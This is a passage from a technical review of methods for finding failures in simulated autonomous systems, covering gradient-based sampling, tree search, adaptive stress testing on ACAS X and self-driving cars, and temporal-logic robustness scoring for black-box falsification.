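The paper criticises restrictive assumptions, but its own method also depends on several. The simulator, the controller and anything between them must be code that automatic differentiation software can process, in this case a tool for the Julia language, which rules out a supplier's compiled module. The tester must also be able to compute a distance to failure for every safe rollout, so a requirement that gives only a yes or no cannot be used. The disturbances must be continuous, and their density p(x) must be known. None of the three experiments includes the starting state among the disturbances, so they do not address the complaint about starting conditions either.

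To meet the first requirement, Delecki and colleagues had to replace the lander's controller. The original was a table that listed an action for each cell of a grid of states. Within a cell the action is constant, so the gradient is zero, and at the edge of a cell the action jumps. They therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table and searched for failures of the network. This loses nothing if the network will fly the lander. But if the table will, each failure found is only a candidate, and the tester has to replay its sensor errors against the table, which the paper does not report doing. Replaying also can't reveal failures that only the table has. For systems that can't be differentiated, Delecki and colleagues suggest searching a surrogate.

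### Langevin sampling, with and without gradients

*A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) used gradients to repair a system as well as to break it. The method alternates between sampling disturbances that make the current design fail and sampling designs that withstand the current disturbances. It requires a simulator and a cost function that software can differentiate almost everywhere, and continuous disturbances with a known probability density. The test systems included a model of an F-16 fighter with 15 state variables, more than any neural-network benchmark in the 2026 verification competition, and a formation of drones in a wind field described by 1,280 numbers. *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) extended the method to systems that steer by camera.

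Both papers use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, a simpler relative of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that takes one gradient step per proposal:

x′ = x + η · ∇log q(x) + √(2η) · z

Here η is the step size and z is a list of standard Gaussian random numbers. The middle term pushes the proposal towards more probable failures, and the last term adds random exploration. The algorithm then accepts or rejects x′ by a rule that corrects for the push. Without the middle term, the algorithm becomes random-walk Metropolis–Hastings, which needs no gradients. The two samplers are otherwise identical, so comparing them isolates the effect of the gradient.

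The target differs from that of Delecki and colleagues. If ρ(x) is the robustness of a rollout, Dawson and colleagues sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · e^(−τ · g(ρ(x)))

The function g leaves positive robustness unchanged and levels off at −1 for severe failures. The sample therefore still includes near misses, and severe failures are weighted up to e (about 2.7) times as heavily as borderline ones. The samples are useful for repairing a controller, but they do not follow the failure distribution.

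When the tempering factor τ is zero, the target is p(x), which is easy to sample. The algorithm raises τ towards 1 over the rounds, so the samples spread out first and settle into the various failure modes later. The evidence that tempering helps is thin. Dawson and colleagues present it as their way of handling multiple failure modes, but in the earlier paper Dawson and Fan found it unnecessary on every problem they studied.

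Gradients for a camera-guided car also have to pass through the image. Dawson and colleagues wrote their own simulator and renderer because they could not use CARLA, an established driving simulator, for work that needs gradients. Occlusion is the hard part, because a pixel's colour jumps as the edge of one car moves across another. Blurring the scene smooths the jump. A differentiable renderer may not be essential for finding failures, though. Dawson and colleagues note that KING, an earlier method for generating dangerous traffic, found failures without including the renderer in its gradients, but could not repair controllers that depend on vision.

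### What the theorems cover

Both papers prove that Langevin sampling gets close to its target in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the dimension d, whereas the number for random search over a grid grows exponentially. This appears to strongly support using gradients, but the theorem holds only under two conditions. The slope of the cost must change at a rate of at most L. Outside some ball of radius R, the log of p(x) must curve downwards at a rate of at least m, with m larger than L. According to the papers, the first condition is hard to check and fails when rigid bodies touch.

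In Dawson and Fan's proof, the constant in front of d² contains the factor e^(40LR²). When L and R both equal 1, this factor is about 2 × 10¹⁷, so the bound is far too loose for a tester to use in deciding how long to run the sampler.

The condition is also more restrictive than it looks for Gaussian disturbances. The log of a Gaussian density curves downwards at the same rate everywhere. If that rate exceeds any upward curvature the cost can add, the log of the combined target also curves downwards everywhere, so the target has only one peak. The theorem would then not apply to a target with separate peaks for left and right falls, which was the reason for sampling.

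### What the gradients gained

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. Dawson and Fan report that the gradient-based version converged more than twice as fast as the gradient-free one, with a larger advantage in higher dimensions. Dawson and colleagues give up to 10 times lower cost and up to half as many iterations. These are counts of iterations, however, and each one takes longer with gradients. The later paper timed single rollouts:

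| Task | Without gradients (s) | With gradients (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation of 10 drones | 0.628 | 0.714 | 1.1 |
| Power grid, 57 nodes | 0.0107 | 0.0136 | 1.3 |
| Search by 12 robots | 0.0046 | 0.0107 | 2.3 |
| Car on a highway, with camera | 0.70 | 1.72 | 2.5 |
| Car at an intersection, with camera | 2.22 | 6.65 | 3.0 |
| Drone among obstacles, with camera | 0.39 | 1.83 | 4.7 |

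For the drone formation and the power grid, computing gradients adds almost no time, so needing fewer iterations makes the search faster. For the camera tasks, it makes each rollout take 2.5 to 4.7 times as long, so even halving the number of iterations would not save time. Gradients also helped less reliably on the camera tasks. An existing gradient-based method did no better there than a gradient-free one, and Dawson and colleagues suggest that poor gradients from the renderer may be the reason. Their own gradient-based sampler did better on some of these tasks. They attribute this to its accept-or-reject step, which rejects large steps in bad directions.

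It is not clear how much of the gain comes from searching for failures. The convergence figures show how well the repaired design performs, and gradients help with the repair too. A camera-guided policy can have more than 60,000 parameters to adjust during repair, while the failure search covers at most 30 disturbance variables. In the later paper, the gradient-based version is also the only one that finishes with some rounds of plain gradient descent.

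The same paper includes a hardware test in which a one-tenth-scale car has to overtake two others. The worst case predicted in simulation caused a crash on the real car. The authors then drew 20 disturbances at random and ran both policies on each. The original policy failed in five runs (25%) and the repaired policy in one (5%), which they describe as a fivefold improvement in safety. If the two policies were equally safe, six failures would split at least this favourably for the repaired policy by chance about 9% of the time. In simulation, the failure rates were 4.4% and 0.6% over 1,000 runs, so the real car failed several times more often than the simulated one, both before and after the repair.

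### When simulator gradients mislead

Differentiable simulators are no longer scarce, at least for robots. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo with its MJX version, DiffTaichi, and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton, all of which provide derivatives on graphics processors. But a simulator's gradient can be mathematically correct at a point and still be useless for a search.

Branches in the code are a common reason that gradients miss dangers. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, checks its distance sensor every 0.1 s and brakes fully once the reading falls below 20 m. A small sensor error usually doesn't change when the car brakes, so the gradient of the final gap with respect to that error is exactly zero. A slightly larger error delays braking by one check, and the car travels 2 m further before it starts to slow down, but the gradient doesn't reflect this.

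*Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of estimating gradients in robot control. One differentiates through the simulator. The other adds random noise to the inputs and observes how the outcome varies, which requires only rollouts. If the outcome is a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, the simulator's gradient is zero at every sample, even though the average outcome under noise depends on the input. Because all the samples agree, this incorrect estimate looks precise.

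Replacing the jump with a steep ramp, as many simulators do for friction and contact, does not help much. Suppose the gradient is 1,000 on a ramp that one sample in 1,000 hits, and zero elsewhere. The true average is 1, but a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing only zeros. Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. They also found cases where the problem is that the gradients are noisy. When one block pushed another through a soft spring, simulator gradients optimised the push faster than a gradient-free estimate, but the gradient-free estimate did better when the spring was 100 times as stiff.

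Suh and colleagues, following Metz and colleagues (2021), argue that chaotic motion makes gradients explode. The derivative of the final state is a product with one factor per time step. If each step enlarges a small difference by 20%, the product reaches about 9,000 after 50 steps and 7 × 10¹⁵ after 200. When Suh and colleagues simulated a chaotic double pendulum, the simulator's gradients became noisier than gradient-free estimates as the run grew longer. The running example avoids this as long as its controller keeps damping small differences.

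These results are about training controllers and only partly apply to failure sampling. Wrong gradients can lead an optimiser to the wrong place, but a Langevin or Hamiltonian sampler checks each proposal against the true value of its target, so wrong gradients lead to rejected proposals rather than wrong samples in the long run. Dawson and Fan similarly note that the method stays sound if the simulator is differentiable almost everywhere, but that large jumps can hurt its performance. Convergence may therefore take a very long time, and a sampler that has stalled near its starting points looks much like one that has found every failure.

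Researchers disagree about how often the problem occurs in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the earlier experiments and confirmed the bias in cases built to show it, such as a ball thrown at a wall. They then tried three standard tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a one-legged robot, and moving a four-legged robot. They made ground contact 50 times stiffer than usual for the one-legged robot and 10 times stiffer for the four-legged one. Simulator gradients alone worked on the cart but did poorly on both robots. Mixing the two kinds of gradient, with more weight on whichever was less noisy at each time step, worked on all three tasks without any test for bias. The researchers conclude that noise was the main obstacle in these tasks.

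That is encouraging for gradient-based search, since noise is easier to detect than bias. But the evidence is limited, because a walking robot touches the ground at almost every step and each contact matters only a little. A safety failure may instead depend on a single rare event, such as one missed braking threshold, and the constructed cases are closer to that situation. Neither paper tests a search for failures.

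Testers can also soften the contact in the simulator until the gradients become useful. Suh and colleagues point out that a gentler friction ramp gives better gradients but less realistic motion. Testers can replay each failure found in the softened simulator in the stiff one and discard those that disappear, but the search will miss failures that occur only with stiff contact.

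## The case for using the simulator's state

A tester can read the system's state partway through a run even when a stiff contact or a branch in the code makes the simulator's gradient useless. Some researchers therefore argue that a search needs neither equations nor gradients if it can read the state and control the simulator. If a series of torques has tilted the pendulum by 0.3 rad after 2 s, the run has not failed, but the tilted state is a better place to continue the search from than upright. A search that receives only one number at the end of each run cannot continue from that intermediate state.

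### Growing a tree of states

The best-known method of this kind is the rapidly-exploring random tree, which comes from robot path planning. A path planner looks for steering commands that take a robot to its destination. In safety validation, the disturbances replace the steering commands and the failure set replaces the destination. For the pendulum, the basic algorithm in the survey by Corso and colleagues runs as follows:

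1. Start a tree with one node, the initial state.
2. Draw a random goal state, for example a lean of 0.3 rad with an angular velocity of 0.5 rad/s.
3. Find the node in the tree that is nearest to the goal.
4. Look for a torque that moves the pendulum from that node towards the goal. Without equations, the tester can try several random torques and keep the best.
5. Simulate one time step with that torque and add the new state to the tree.
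6. Repeat until a node lies in the failure set or the budget runs out.

The torques along the branch to the failed node form the failure trajectory. Random goals often fall in parts of the state space that the tree has not reached, so the tree tends to grow outwards. The tree can also add a tenth push to a branch that already contains nine, which helps because independent draws rarely produce ten pushes that reinforce each other.

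Step 3 needs a measure of distance, which is hard to choose. The pendulum's angle is in radians and its velocity in radians per second, so someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other. A node can also be close to the goal but moving away from it. Lee and colleagues object that the right distance is unclear when a state has many variables of different types and scales. The survey describes partial remedies. J. Kim and colleagues (2005) replaced distance with an estimate of the time needed to reach the goal, and penalised nodes that kept failing to produce new states. For systems that switch between modes, Plaku, Kavraki and Vardi (2007), in *Hybrid Systems*, used the possible mode changes to guide the tree.

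### The cost of replay

In step 5, the simulator has to start from the chosen node. If it can save and restore its state, each new node takes one simulated step, so a tree with 10,000 nodes takes about 10,000 steps when the search tries one torque per node. A simulator that can only start from the beginning must replay the whole branch each time. If the nodes are spread evenly over the pendulum's 50 time steps, the average branch is about 25 steps long, and the same tree takes about 250,000 steps. The ratio grows with the length of the run, and for a run of 500 steps, replaying would take about 250 times as many steps as restoring.

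Restoring a saved state takes time and storage. If loading one takes as long as simulating 24 steps, restoring saves almost no time on the pendulum tree. Storage can run out because a driving simulator has to save the state of every vehicle, sensor and software module. A tester can instead save only the nodes at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 and replay from the last saved one. This takes about 55,000 simulation steps and less than a tenth of the storage needed to save every node.

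Replay also depends on exact repeatability. Suppose thread timing gives each step a 1% chance of producing a different result. A branch of 25 steps then replays correctly 78% of the time, and a full run of 50 steps 61%. After one deviation, the simulator is no longer at the node the search selected, so the search applies the next torque from a state that is not in the tree. The pendulum's controller may damp a small difference before it matters, but a chaotic system would enlarge it.

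Save and restore avoids this problem during the search, because every saved node is a state the simulator reached. But if a step on the branch to a failure is unrepeatable, an engineer who runs the same torques from the start may see the pendulum stay upright.

### Segments with gaps between them

A tree search has to reach a failure through one unbroken chain of states. Multiple shooting drops that requirement during the search. It simulates many short segments from different starting states, looks for a sequence of segments that leads from the system's initial state to a failure, and then tries to close the gaps between consecutive segments.

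*A Trajectory Splicing Approach to Concretizing Counterexamples for Hybrid Systems*, the 2013 forerunner by Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, used optimisation to close the gaps between the end of one segment and the start of the next. This requires information about how a segment's end moves when its starting state or disturbance changes. According to the survey, that information came from the system's equations or gradients, so the method was not suitable for a black box.

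A year later, *Multiple Shooting, CEGAR-based Falsification for Hybrid Systems*, by Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, replaced the optimisation with a graph search over a grid. The algorithm divides the state space into cells and draws a few random states and disturbances in each cell it reaches. It simulates one short segment from each state and records the cell where the segment ends. These records form a graph, which the algorithm searches for a route from a starting cell to a failure cell. It then runs the disturbances along that route as one continuous simulation. If that run does not fail, the algorithm makes the cells smaller and samples again, but only along the routes it has found.

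Refinement is needed because the gaps between segments can produce false failures. With cells 0.1 rad wide, one segment may end at one edge of a cell and the next may start at the opposite edge. Five such gaps in a row could take the pendulum to 0.5 rad without any torque. With cells 0.001 rad wide, 50 gaps add up to at most 0.05 rad. But smaller cells mean more of them, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, even though the program stores only the cells it visits.

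The 2014 method thus needs no equations, but it needs more control over the simulator than a tree search does. A tree search restarts from states the simulator has already visited, which replay can reproduce. Multiple shooting starts from random states inside a cell, so the tester must be able to set the simulator to any chosen state. For a controller with memory, this includes setting the memory to values consistent with the rest of the state. *Symbolic-Numeric Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Software*, a later paper by Zutshi, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, again uses some knowledge of the system. It simulates the physical part numerically but analyses the controller's software symbolically, tracking whole ranges of inputs through the program at once.

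### Adaptive stress testing

Tree-based methods and multiple shooting search for any failure. Lee and colleagues argue that finding any failure is not enough in many domains, because some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the test vehicle's lane too late for any controller to avoid a collision. Their method, adaptive stress testing, searches for the most likely failure.

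It treats the search as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choices in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The search is the decision-maker, and its actions are the disturbances. At each time step it receives a reward:

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) for each disturbance while the run continues;
- a fixed bonus R_E if the run ends in failure;
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the miss distance, meaning how close the run came to failing.

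Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the failure with the highest total reward is the most likely one. For a pendulum with a torque spread of 0.1 N m, a torque of x lowers the reward by 50x² compared with no torque. Ten torques of 0.1 N m lower it by 5 in total, while a single torque of 1 N m lowers it by 50, so the reward steers the search toward a series of small pushes.

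The bonus has to be large because the pendulum's miss distance is at most 0.5. Without a bonus, the search would score higher by leaving the pendulum alone than by taking a penalty of 5 to make it fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses a large penalty instead. A driving run that ends without a collision loses 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.

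The sum is also flawed because it depends on the length of the run and the units of torque. A run stops when it fails, so an early failure has fewer terms than a late one. With torques in N m, the probability density at zero is about 4, so a step without any torque adds the logarithm of 4, about 1.4, to the sum. This favours late failures. If the same torques were measured in thousandths of a N m, every step's reward would be negative, which would favour early failures. Later studies of cars replace the log-likelihood with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a disturbance is relative to its normal spread. This removes the dependence on units, but every unusual step still lowers the total reward, so late failures remain at a disadvantage.

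### Random seeds in place of the state

The first large test involved ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration supplied prototypes as compiled files that hid their internal state. Lee and colleagues therefore used the kind of search that the Stanford AI Lab describes, which controls a run only through random seeds. At each time step, the search chose a new seed instead of a disturbance, and the simulator used that seed to draw the pilots' next manoeuvres from a statistical model of US air traffic. The list of seeds used so far stood in for the state, since replaying it always led to the same situation.

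To choose the seeds, they used Monte Carlo tree search. Each iteration starts a new run from the beginning and follows branches that have earned high rewards. At each node, it picks the seed with the largest value of

Q + c · √(log N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to the node, and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed there. The second term is larger for seeds that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its weight. When the run leaves the known part of the tree, random seeds complete it, and the result updates the averages. The search also has to limit how many seeds it tries at each node, or it would never return to any of them. With the study's settings, a node with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.

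This version doesn't need to see the simulator's state or to save and restore it, because every iteration starts from the beginning. But the seeds must control every random event in the simulator, and the simulator must report the likelihood of each step. The search also cannot refine a promising action, for example by making a turn slightly sharper, because neighbouring seeds such as 41 and 42 may produce completely different manoeuvres.

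Tree search still found failures, defined here as near mid-air collisions under the same 500-foot and 100-foot limits as in the temporal-logic example. It found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 iterations for each, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 for each. Random sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time. These proportions are not failure rates, because the encounters began in configurations likely to lead to a near-collision. For the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no failure existed or the search had missed one.

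Many of the two-aircraft failures combined several unlikely events. In one, an aircraft received an instruction to climb, but its simulated pilot took five seconds to react. The two aircraft crossed in altitude during that time, so the aircraft told to climb began from below the other. The three-aircraft tests exposed a design fault. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages and were told to fly at the same vertical rate, so they gained no separation. Because the developers already knew about this fault, it is good evidence that the method finds real problems, but it doesn't show that the method found one they would have missed.

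Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails but TCAS, the older system, does not. They ran two simulators on the same seeds and rewarded failure in only one of them. The search found such a failure in 10 of 2,700 encounters, compared with 22 when it looked for cases where only TCAS fails. These results agree with earlier random-sampling studies that found ACAS X safer. The search also gave the developers specific cases where ACAS X did worse, in some of them because it issues its warnings later.

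### A network that remembers

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method from aircraft to cars and replaced tree search with a neural network that chose each disturbance. The network needed the simulator's state as input, so the method again assumed that this state was visible. The network also had to be trained separately for each starting condition.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, removed both limits with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Its inputs are the starting condition and the previous disturbance. If the simulator is deterministic, the starting condition and all past disturbances determine the current state, so the network can learn what it needs from them. As with seeds, the method doesn't need to see the state because it controls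 all the randomness. Unlike seeds, though, the disturbances are ordinary numerical values, so the network can learn that similar disturbances have similar effects.

The test used a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing. Five numbers described the starting condition, and their ranges were divided into 32 boxes. Starting from the centre of each box, tree search found a collision in 21 cases, the network that read the state in 29, and a recurrent network trained for that starting point without seeing the state in 30. Hiding the state therefore did not reduce the number of collisions found on this small problem.

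A single recurrent network trained on all starting conditions found collisions from 25 of the 32 box centres. When it could start anywhere in a box, it found collisions in all 32 boxes, but the other methods did not have that option. Its main advantage was that it found more likely collisions. Even from the box centres, its best collision required less unusual disturbances than any the other methods found.

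### From a cheap simulator to a costly one

All these versions need tens of thousands of simulated steps, which may be too many for a simulator that renders sensor data and runs the full driving software. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer, 2021) first searches for a failure in a faster simulator, then uses the backward algorithm to adapt it to the slower one.

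Suppose the fast simulator has produced a collision after 50 steps. The search starts the slow simulator 10 steps before the end of that trajectory and trains a network to cause a collision from there. Once the network succeeds, the search moves the starting point back 4 steps, and the network has to learn only the new part. This repeats until the run starts from the beginning of the trajectory. Random variation during training lets the network depart from the original disturbances where the two simulators differ. If the starting point moves back five times in a row without a collision, the method rejects the failure as a product of the fast simulator.

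| What the cheap simulator simplifies | Costly steps, direct search | Costly steps, backward algorithm | Costly steps, also reusing the trained network | Cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 | 25,600 |
| State rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 | 57,200 |
| No filter on the sensor readings | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 | 112,000 |
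| Simple sensor noise instead of simulated lidar | 135,000 | 6,330 | Not possible | 100,000 |

In the first three cases, the backward algorithm without the reused network takes more steps in total than the direct search, so it saves computing time only if steps in the fast simulator are quick enough. For the missing filter, they must take less than about a quarter as long as steps in the slow simulator. Reusing the network from the fast simulator saved more steps, but Koren and colleagues also saw it fail in cases where training a new network succeeded.

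DriveSim, an industrial simulator from NVIDIA, shows how much longer a step can take in one simulator than in another. After 265,450 steps in a faster simulator, the method found a collision in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took 10 hours. Running the earlier steps in DriveSim at the same speed would have taken 27 days. However, the driving policy was a simple car-following formula, so this tested the search on an industrial simulator but not on industrial driving software.

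The method no longer assumes that the simulator of interest is fast, but it does assume that a faster simulator has similar failures. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that a failure with no close counterpart in the faster simulator may become harder to find, because the search concentrates on what it has already seen. The method also assumes again that the simulator of interest can save and restore its state, since most runs start partway along a trajectory. If the simulator had to replay the beginning each time, running 10 steps near the end would again mean simulating 50.

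### Working backwards from the crash

If the tester can see the full state and the simulator is deterministic, dynamic programming can use that information more completely. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, calculate v(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure. It is 1 for a failed state and 0 for a run that has ended safely. For every other state,

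v(s) = Σ p(x | s) · v(f(s, x))

where the sum covers all possible disturbances. The calculation works backwards like Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, but it averages over the disturbances instead of taking the worst. The search then draws each disturbance with probability

π(x | s) = p(x | s) · v(f(s, x)) / v(s)

Suppose another driver accelerates hard with probability 0.001 and otherwise drives normally. The probability of a collision is 0.5 if the driver accelerates hard and 0.001 if not. Then v(s) is about 0.0015, and the search chooses the hard acceleration about a third of the time. When the probabilities of each step are multiplied over a whole trajectory, all the values of v cancel except the first and the last, so the samples follow the failure distribution exactly. The same rule can serve as a state-dependent proposal distribution for estimating P(fail).

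The number of states limits this approach. In the authors' test, a car under test turns left at a junction. Each car's position, speed, lane and turn signal give 900 combinations. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, which a computer can handle, but five have about 6 × 10¹⁴. The authors therefore split the five-car scene into four pairs, each containing the car under test and one other. They solved each pair separately and trained a neural network to combine the results:

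v(s) ≈ w₀(s) · v₀(s) + w₁(s) · v₁(s) + … + w₄(s) · v₄(s)

Here v₁ to v₄ are the estimates from the pairs, v₀ is an extra estimate that the network learns from runs of the full scene, and the weights always add up to 1.

| | Failure rate, two cars | Failure rate, five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.008 | 0.0011 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | 0.0027 |
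| Dynamic programming | 0.167 | 0.222 |

With five cars, the method found about 200 times as many failures per run as random sampling. If v were exact, every run that started where failure was possible would fail, so these rates also suggest substantial approximation error, at least in the five-car scene. The failures were somewhat less likely on average than those from random sampling, which again suggests that the samples did not follow the failure distribution exactly.

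Splitting the scene works when one other driver causes the crash. In the five-car example, a driver signals a turn but goes straight on, and the car under test pulls out too early. Suppose instead that one car brakes hard while another blocks the only escape route. Neither car would endanger the car under test on its own, so v₁ to v₄ are all close to zero. Because the weights add up to 1, no weighting of these four can give a high value. Only v₀ could reveal the danger, and it has to be learned from runs in which such crashes may hardly ever occur.

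Corso and colleagues also let only one of the four other cars act unusually at each time step. This cuts the number of possible disturbances from 2,401 to 28, but two drivers can no longer brake at the same instant. They can still brake one step apart, 0.18 s in this simulator. Corso and colleagues accept that the restriction makes the possible failures less complex.

### One kind of failure

A common objection is that these searches keep finding the same kind of failure. A tree-based search can stop at its first failure. Stress testing aims at a single optimum, so its failures become more alike as it gets closer. Corso, Du and colleagues found this repetition in a test with two cars and two pedestrians. The leading car usually stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it, which counted as a failure although the car could hardly have done better.

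The paper proposes two changes to the reward. One counts a collision only if the car behaved improperly beforehand, according to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules. With the paper's settings, a car travelling at 11.2 m/s (25 mph) must stay at least 9.1 m from a stationary obstacle ahead, and must brake at 0.7 g if it gets closer. The paper compares 1,000 disturbance trajectories drawn from each version of the search. With the ordinary reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, it was partly at fault in every collision, and in most of them it behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

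This makes the failures more useful to an engineer, but the result now depends on the rules. The paper assumes a reaction time of zero because its simulated car has no delay, and it warns that industrial users should choose these settings with care. A more cautious car might also have avoided some collisions that the rules excuse.

The other change gives a higher reward to failures whose paths differ from those already found. The search divides each path into the same number of segments and measures the average distance between corresponding segments. This discourages near copies, but failures with different paths do not always have different causes. For example, a pedestrian who walks into a stopped car from the left follows a very different path from one who walks into it from the right, but an engineer learns the same thing from both failures.

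Varying the starting conditions is a simpler answer. Lee and colleagues ran a separate search for each of their 100 two-aircraft encounters and found several kinds of failure, including badly timed altitude crossings, fast turns and pilots who at first manoeuvred against their instructions. For tree search, the survey describes growing a separate tree for each choice of fixed parameters and dropping trees that have stopped growing. Both approaches multiply the computation needed, and neither guarantees finding a second kind of failure from the same starting point.

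## The case for using only inputs and outputs

Most of the searches described so far need to read or restore the simulator's state, or control all its randomness. A tester may be unable to do any of these if suppliers deliver compiled modules and the simulator only runs from start to finish. Corso and colleagues argue that black-box methods suit a much broader class of systems because they need no description of the design, and that they are often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. On the strictest version of this view, a validation method should require only a way to run the system on a chosen input and a score for each run, so that the same tool can test a pacemaker, an aircraft and a car.

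### How a formula becomes a score

The score is usually the robustness of a temporal-logic formula. A program computes it from the innermost part of the formula outwards:

- A basic condition scores its margin. For "the gap is at least 10 m", the score is the gap minus 10.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest score over its time interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.
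- "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of B's score and A's score with the sign reversed.

Suppose a car may briefly come closer than 10 m to the car ahead but must soon drop back. The formula is □[0,3] ◇[0,2] (gap ≥ 10), where the diamond stands for "eventually". At every moment in the first 3 s, the gap must reach 10 m either immediately or at some point in the following 2 s. With one reading per second, the calculation looks like this:

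| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (m) | 14 | 11 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| Margin (m) | 4 | 1 | −2 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Largest margin from now to 2 s later | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | | |

The smallest number in the last row is 1, so the robustness is 1 and the car meets the requirement.

That result depends on a single reading, the gap at 1 s. If that gap grows from 11 m to 12 m, the robustness rises from 1 to 2. Any further growth has no effect, because the period starting at 2 s then has the smallest value. If the gap at 1 s shrinks, the robustness falls until the gap reaches 8 m and then stays at −2. A plot of the robustness against this reading is a slope between two flat stretches, with a corner at each end. Formulas with more nested minima and maxima can have many more corners. Small changes to the gaps at 2 s and 3 s, when the car is too close, don't affect the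 robustness.

### When one variable hides another

Combining variables with different scales causes another problem. A standard test model of a car with an automatic transmission has this requirement: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 s, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 s. To violate it, the search has to keep the engine slow and still make the car go too fast. The robustness is the larger of two numbers:

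max( peak engine speed − 3,000, 35 − peak car speed in the first 4 s )

Suppose the engine peaks at 4,000 rpm and the car at a speed of 20. The two numbers are 1,000 and 15, so the robustness is 1,000. If the car's speed rose to 34, the car would be much closer to a violation, but the robustness would still be 1,000. The car's speed affects the robustness only when the engine's peak falls below about 3,015 rpm. Until then, the search can lower the robustness only by slowing the engine, which will usually slow the car as well.

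Rescaling the variables requires their ranges, and Corso and colleagues point out that these may not be known in advance. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, ForeSee, that avoids comparing variables on different scales. It measures the margin for only one part of the formula at a time and treats the other parts as true or false. It uses a tree search over the formula's structure to select which part to measure.

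Another tool, ATheNA, combines robustness with a second score that an engineer writes by hand. For the competition, its developers reverse-engineered each model to design these scores. For two of the gear-change requirements they gave robustness no weight, and for one of these they steered the first three throttle settings towards 35%, 0% and 50%. The tool still only runs the model and reads a score, but the score is now based on knowledge of how the model works.

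### Three ways to lower the score

Simulated annealing, which ATheNA uses, works with one input at a time. For the pendulum, it goes as follows:

1. Start with a random list of 50 torques and compute its robustness.
2. Change some of the torques at random and run the pendulum again.
3. If the robustness is lower, keep the new list. If it has risen by Δ, keep the new list with probability e^(−Δ/T).
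4. Reduce the "temperature" T slightly and return to step 2.

The search accepts a rise of 0.05 in the score about 37% of the time when T is 0.05, but less than 1% of the time when T is 0.01. Accepting worse inputs early on helps it escape local minima. The method assumes that small changes to the input usually make small changes to the score, and that T suits the size of the scores. At a temperature that works for the pendulum, the search would reject almost every rise in a score measured in hundreds of rpm.

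Evolutionary search keeps a population of inputs. In each round, it selects those with the lowest scores, combines parts of them and makes random changes. It can handle inputs that are not numbers, such as whether a road user is a pedestrian or a cyclist. But combining inputs helps only if useful parts of two inputs work together. If one list of torques nearly topples the pendulum to the left and another nearly topples it to the right, half of each may leave it upright. ForeSee uses a variant called CMA-ES, which draws new inputs from a Gaussian distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones. CMA-ES needs numerical inputs and works best when good inputs lie close together.

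Bayesian optimisation is meant for simulators that take a long time to run. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the inputs tested so far. For any untested input x, the model gives a predicted robustness m(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule then tests the input with the smallest value of

m(x) − 2σ(x)

Suppose one input has a predicted robustness of 0.30 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.35 with an uncertainty of 0.20. The rule gives 0.20 for the first and −0.05 for the second, so the search tests the second input, which has a higher predicted robustness but is more likely to be a failure.

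The uncertainty estimate is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. The tester must choose a kernel, a function that specifies how similar the scores of nearby inputs should be. Elimelech and colleagues object that testers often choose such assumptions because they make computation easier, not because they are known to be true, and that complex requirements can violate them. Part-X, a method in the Ψ-TaLiRo toolbox, assumes less. It divides the input space into regions and fits a separate model in each, so robustness only has to be locally continuous.

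### Inputs that nobody can choose in advance

Elimelech and colleagues raise the more basic objection that most falsification methods treat the input as a signal whose values the tester can choose freely within a fixed range. This makes sense for wind, the position of a leading car or the blood glucose level in a test of an insulin pump. But what a camera or a lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) detects depends on where the vehicle is, so the tester cannot choose it freely.

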